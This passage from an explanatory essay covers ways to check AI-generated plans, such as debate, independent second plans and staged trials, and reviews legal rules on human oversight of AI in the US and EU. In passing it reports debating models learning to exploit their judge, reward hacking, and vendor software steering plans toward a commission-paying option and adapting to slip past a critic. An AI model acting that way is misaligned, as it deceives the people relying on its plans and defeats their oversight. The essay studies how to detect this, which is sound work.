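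Debate helped AI judges less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. When several copies of the same model deliberated, copies that started in a correct minority abandoned the right answer more often than copies in a mistaken minority adopted it. Carro and colleagues also cite recent work that used debate to train models. In one study, debate reduced reward hacking, while in another the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

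Debate is harder to apply to a plan, because somebody must first choose the two positions. Debaters arguing over whether to lend 2,000 fans or 3,000 won't discuss the shopping centre. In these experiments, both debaters were also copies of the same model. If both copies had the same instruction to favour the shopping centre, neither would have a reason to bring that up.

### A second plan

A checker can ask someone else to write a plan for the same goal and then look at where the two plans differ. This requires no special skill at finding faults, but it works only if the planners make different mistakes.

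If a share *p* of each planner's plans is wrong and their mistakes have correlation *r*, the chance that the second plan is right when the first is wrong is

(1 − p)(1 − r)

A correlation of 0 means that one planner's mistake doesn't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always fail together.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. For each pair of models, the correlation between their errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with a typical range of 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. The table shows what correlations like these would mean if 10% of plans were wrong.

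| Second planner | Correlation of mistakes | Wrong plans that a correct second plan would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 90% |
| As similar as two human forecasters | 0.2 | 72% |
| As similar as two of these LLMs | 0.77 | 21% |

This is only an illustration, because the formula treats each plan as either right or wrong, while a forecast can be slightly wrong. It is also a little pessimistic, because two wrong plans may differ, which can still alert the checker.

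Kim, Garg and colleagues found similar results for multiple-choice tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Among 71 models, two that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A city that picks the two best models may therefore get two that tend to make the same mistakes. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong answers or faulty answer keys, which a real plan doesn't have.

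AI judges are also less reliable when they make the same errors as the models they judge. When a model graded other models' answers, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

The second planner should not see the first plan, given how strongly the physicians' answers influenced the AI in Everett's trial. It should also use different data, so that it doesn't repeat the first planner's errors. Any model that reads the city's database will send people to the library with the broken air conditioning, but a caretaker who has worked at the library since spring would not. Similarly, any analyst who relied on the targeting database would have listed the school in Minab as a military site.

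Two good plans will also differ in many harmless ways, such as which library opens first. Comparing assumptions is usually quicker than comparing whole plans. If one plan is based on 60% of people answering the phone and the other on 35%, the city knows it should test how many people answer.

### One stage at a time

People can test a plan's assumptions by carrying out a small part of it first. Before they start, they write down what the plan predicts and what result would make them stop. For example, if a city plans to have volunteers phone 5,000 people, the volunteers can first call 100 of them, expecting 60 to answer, and stop to revise the plan if fewer than 50 do.

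This rule stops the plan by mistake only about 2% of the time if the true answer rate is 60%, and stops it about 97% of the time if the true rate is 40%. Without a rule, someone who sees 42 answers can easily decide that it was a bad day to call. An answer rate of 40% would leave 3,000 people without contact instead of 2,000, so the city would need more volunteers to knock on doors.

The order of the steps matters too. Opening the libraries on a warm weekend in June costs little and would reveal the broken air conditioning, and the city can close them again on Monday. If the supplier won't take the fans back, the city should buy them last. Network engineers stage their changes the same way, and planning one stage at a time also suits MONA. A validator can check the whole plan in advance against a rule as simple as never booking a volunteer in two places at once.

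Small trials often miss rare harms. If a step seriously harms one person in 1,000, a trial with 100 people has a 90% chance of harming nobody. Trials can also mislead when conditions change. When homes are at 28°C, the fans will work well and residents will like them. The city might then buy thousands more, although the danger appears only above 40°C. A written prediction should therefore state the conditions under which the plan has to work, so that nobody treats success at 28°C as evidence that the plan is safe above 40°C.

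Testing a plan in stages also takes time. A city can prepare in June for August heat, but it can't spend a week testing its plan once the heat has arrived.

### What would catch the shopping centre?

The table shows how each method would probably do against the city's four faults.

| Method | Fans above 40°C | Broken air conditioning | Unanswered calls | Shopping centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed warning | Only if it prompts someone to look up the risk | No | No | No |
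| Checker outlines a plan first | If the checker knows the risk | If the checker knows the building | If the checker has run a phone campaign | If the checker thinks of the sports hall |
| Explanation with sources | Yes, if the source gives a temperature limit | No, the source is the database | Yes, if the 60% has no good source | Only if it compares all the cool buildings |
| AI critic | Likely | No, if it has the same data | May question the 60% | If it compares distances and has no stake |
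| Second plan | If the planner doesn't share the mistake | Only with different data | If the planner assumes another rate | If the planner has no stake |
| Trial in June | No, and it may encourage more fans | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The honest mistakes make the plan fail at its own goal, so a checker can find them by testing whether the plan works. The shopping centre passes that test because it is cool and open late, and people who go there will be safe. A checker can discover the steering only by comparing the shopping centre with the options the plan didn't choose, or by learning who pays the vendor.

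Steering sometimes makes a plan fail, and ordinary tests can then catch the failure. If the shopping centre were too far for people to reach on foot, a trial that counted arrivals would show a problem, whatever its cause. The checker should choose what to count, because a proposer with another aim could suggest a measure, such as visitor satisfaction, on which its favoured option does well.

Planners that make different mistakes may still stand to gain from the same plan. Two rival AI companies might both earn commissions from the shopping centre, and their models' plans would then agree on sending people there because of the commissions. A retired city nurse might make many of the same medical mistakes as the LLM but has nothing to gain from sending people to the shops. To catch steering, the city needs at least one planner or critic with no stake in the result.

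Unlike a mistake, steering can also adapt to the check the city uses. If the vendor trains its software on which plans the city's critic rejects, the software may learn to describe the shopping centre in a way the critic accepts. The city can reduce this risk by keeping the critic's objections out of the vendor's training data and changing its checks from time to time.

The city can also test the software directly. As in the loan experiment, which changed only the nationality, the city could swap the names of the shopping centre and the sports hall in the data, keep their locations and opening hours the same, and ask for the plan again several times. If the recommendation depends on the name rather than the distance, the city has good evidence of steering. However, the software might still identify the shopping centre from its address, and someone has to suspect the shopping centre already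 to think of swapping its name.

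## What do laws require of the person who approves?

Some laws require that a person be able to review or overrule a computer's advice, so hospitals, lenders and government agencies have less choice about how to check a plan than the city in the heatwave example had. These laws mostly apply to the companies that make the software and the organisations that use it, not to the person who approves each plan. None of the rules described here sets a minimum share of errors that the person must catch.

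### Advice that a clinician can review

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016. According to the FDA's current guidance, issued on 29 January 2026, exempt software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
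- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace it.
- Its maker intends it to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language how they developed the software, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies. The software should also point out missing information about the patient. In the hernia example, it might warn the surgeon that the file doesn't record whether the patient has a mechanical heart valve.

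Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. A program that estimates someone's future risk of heart disease can therefore fall outside device regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot. Software that advises patients directly is always a device, even if its explanations are clear.

*FDA loosens the reins* (2026), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the January changes as a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But a clinician who sees one option may have trouble judging whether it was the only appropriate one, which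 the clinician especially needs to know if the software's maker earns a commission on the recommended drug.

The fourth criterion also concerns what the software allows clinicians to do, whether or not they do it. The FDA says makers may need to test usability "in some cases", but it does not recommend planting errors to see how many of them clinicians catch.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

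The AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. *Article 14*, in the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes, requires the provider (the company that supplies the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
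- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

People can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it, and flawed advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's trial. A provider could probably document that it had warned users about the bias without showing that the warning helped them catch more errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

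When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work. If each person independently catches 60% of false matches, the two together catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). The gain will be smaller if the same lookalikes fool both of them.

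*Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, tell people when it helps make decisions about them, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but that may be too short if a bad plan takes a year to cause visible harm.

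Competence can also fade if staff rely too much on AI. *The Irish Times* reported a warning about this in *Overreliance on AI risks 'deskilling' health sector staff, report warns* (2026), when Ireland's health-service watchdog published the country's first national guidance on AI in health and social care. A hospital might therefore meet the competence requirement when it installs a system but not five years later.

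None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. Medical devices are in the second group, according to the National Law Review.

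The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change and attributes it to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also weakened a separate duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they must take measures to support that understanding.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and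 contest the decision.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having its software produce only a score and leaving the decision to someone else. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held about her and erase what was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the decisions.

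The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty under the GDPR to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain it.

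This reasoning could matter for other AI advice, since an organisation may not avoid Article 22 merely by having someone approve each recommendation. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, stresses that the result depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The court did not set a percentage at which advice becomes a decision, so a lender that often departed from the score might get a different ruling.

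The percentage of AI plans that people approve would not show whether they were checking properly, since a careful checker can agree with the AI as often as someone who rejects plans at random. If a regulator treated frequent agreement as proof of rubber-stamping, organisations would have a reason to make staff reject good plans just to have rejections on record.

### High-impact AI in US agencies

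The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued the main rules for US federal agencies in 2025, in memo M-25-21. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules just by adding an approver.

Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train and assess the people who operate it, and offer those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place.

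An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Agencies must now disclose these waivers publicly, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The requirements do not apply to intelligence agencies, and pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt under certain conditions.

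The memo presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for allocating care under public insurance. The software in the Medicare pilot seems to fit that description, although officials might argue that the pilot qualifies for the exemption or that the principal basis for denials is the clinicians' reviews.

The memo requires agencies to assess the people who operate the AI, which comes closer than the other rules to requiring evidence about the checkers. An agency could plant errors in their work and count how many they catch, but a short quiz might also meet this requirement.

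### Can a human check make a bad system look safe?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that rules like these can do harm. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. He concluded that these policies rely on oversight that research suggests people can't reliably provide, and that officials then feel safe adopting systems they would otherwise have rejected.

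One of his examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, in sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings with each score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the defendant Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because there is no reason to use the score if it never changes a sentence, and the court's worries still apply if it does.

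Green also argues that human oversight shifts blame onto people with little power. In Detroit, police wrongfully arrested a Black man after face recognition software misidentified him. The software companies blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green thinks those leaders and the companies should have been held responsible.

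His alternative has two stages. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that it improves decisions and that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval through a democratic process. Adding a human approver would not make up for inadequate evidence.

#### What would count as evidence?

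Green's view of human checkers may be too pessimistic. The judges in Dane County did better than the algorithm would have alone, and the call screeners in Allegheny County were good at spotting families whose scores were too low. But results differ so much between settings that an agency can't assume its staff will do as well, which supports his demand for local evidence.

An agency could gather that evidence inexpensively by planting errors in plans its staff review during a trial period, without letting anyone carry those plans out. If the staff caught 14 of 20 errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If they caught 70 of 100, the range would narrow to about 60–78%. These 95% confidence intervals assume that the errors are independent and typical of the ones the system makes. The agency would also need to count how many good plans the staff rejected.

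The result would also need to be compared with current practice. Without an algorithm, people make the decisions, and they also make mistakes, so an imperfect tool with imperfect checkers may still be an improvement. Tests also go out of date when the software changes. The OMB memo partly addresses this by requiring agencies to reassess a system after significant changes, but it doesn't require public approval of each system.

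### What a named approver is still good for

Human approval can be worth requiring even if it catches few errors. Someone who loses a benefit or a loan needs a person who can hear their side, correct a wrong fact and change the decision. An approver might miss a mistake in the file at first but fix it once the applicant points it out. If the approver is named, investigators also know whom to question.

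This is a good reason to have an approver, but it doesn't fully answer Green's objection. An appeal works only if the approver has the authority to change the decision and enough information to explain it, and SCHUFA's customers generally lacked that information. People also have to file the appeal, and in the Medicare pilot the companies keep their payment for any wrong denial that nobody challenges. An appeal can't prevent the harm from an air strike, because it would come after the strike.

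Green's objection about blame is easier to answer. A law can make one named person responsible for the decision and another responsible for the choice to use the system. The OMB memo does something like this by requiring an official to sign for the risk. In Detroit, a similar rule would have put a senior officer's name on the decision to use software that was usually wrong, as well as the detective's name on the arrest.

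### Who is liable when a clinician follows or rejects the AI?

For now, ordinary negligence law mostly determines who must compensate a patient harmed by an AI's plan. None of the rules above settles this, and there seems to be no leading court ruling on a clinician who followed, or rejected, an AI's treatment advice. To win a negligence claim in the United States and many other countries, the patient must usually show that the care fell below what a reasonably competent clinician would have provided, and that this caused the harm.

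Under that test, following the AI is not in itself a defence. A clinician who prescribes donepezil on the software's advice, without checking the patient's slow pulse, would probably be judged much as if they had chosen the drug without the software. Rejecting correct advice is not automatically negligent, especially if the clinician gave the standard treatment. When a clinician is liable, the hospital that employs them will often be liable too.

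This makes it legally safest for clinicians to follow an AI when it recommends the usual treatment and to be wary when it recommends another, even if that treatment is better. This could change as AI improves. If most competent clinicians come to consult it, a court might decide that ignoring its warning falls below the standard of care.

The outcome of a claim against the software's maker is harder to predict, because US courts have not agreed on whether software counts as a product under the laws on defective products. A maker could also shift blame in the way Green describes, by arguing that it designed the software for independent review, as the FDA's exemption requires, and that the clinician was therefore responsible for catching the mistake.

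The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim against the maker of defective software without proving negligence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on negligence claims involving AI, so a claim against the clinician still depends on each country's own law.
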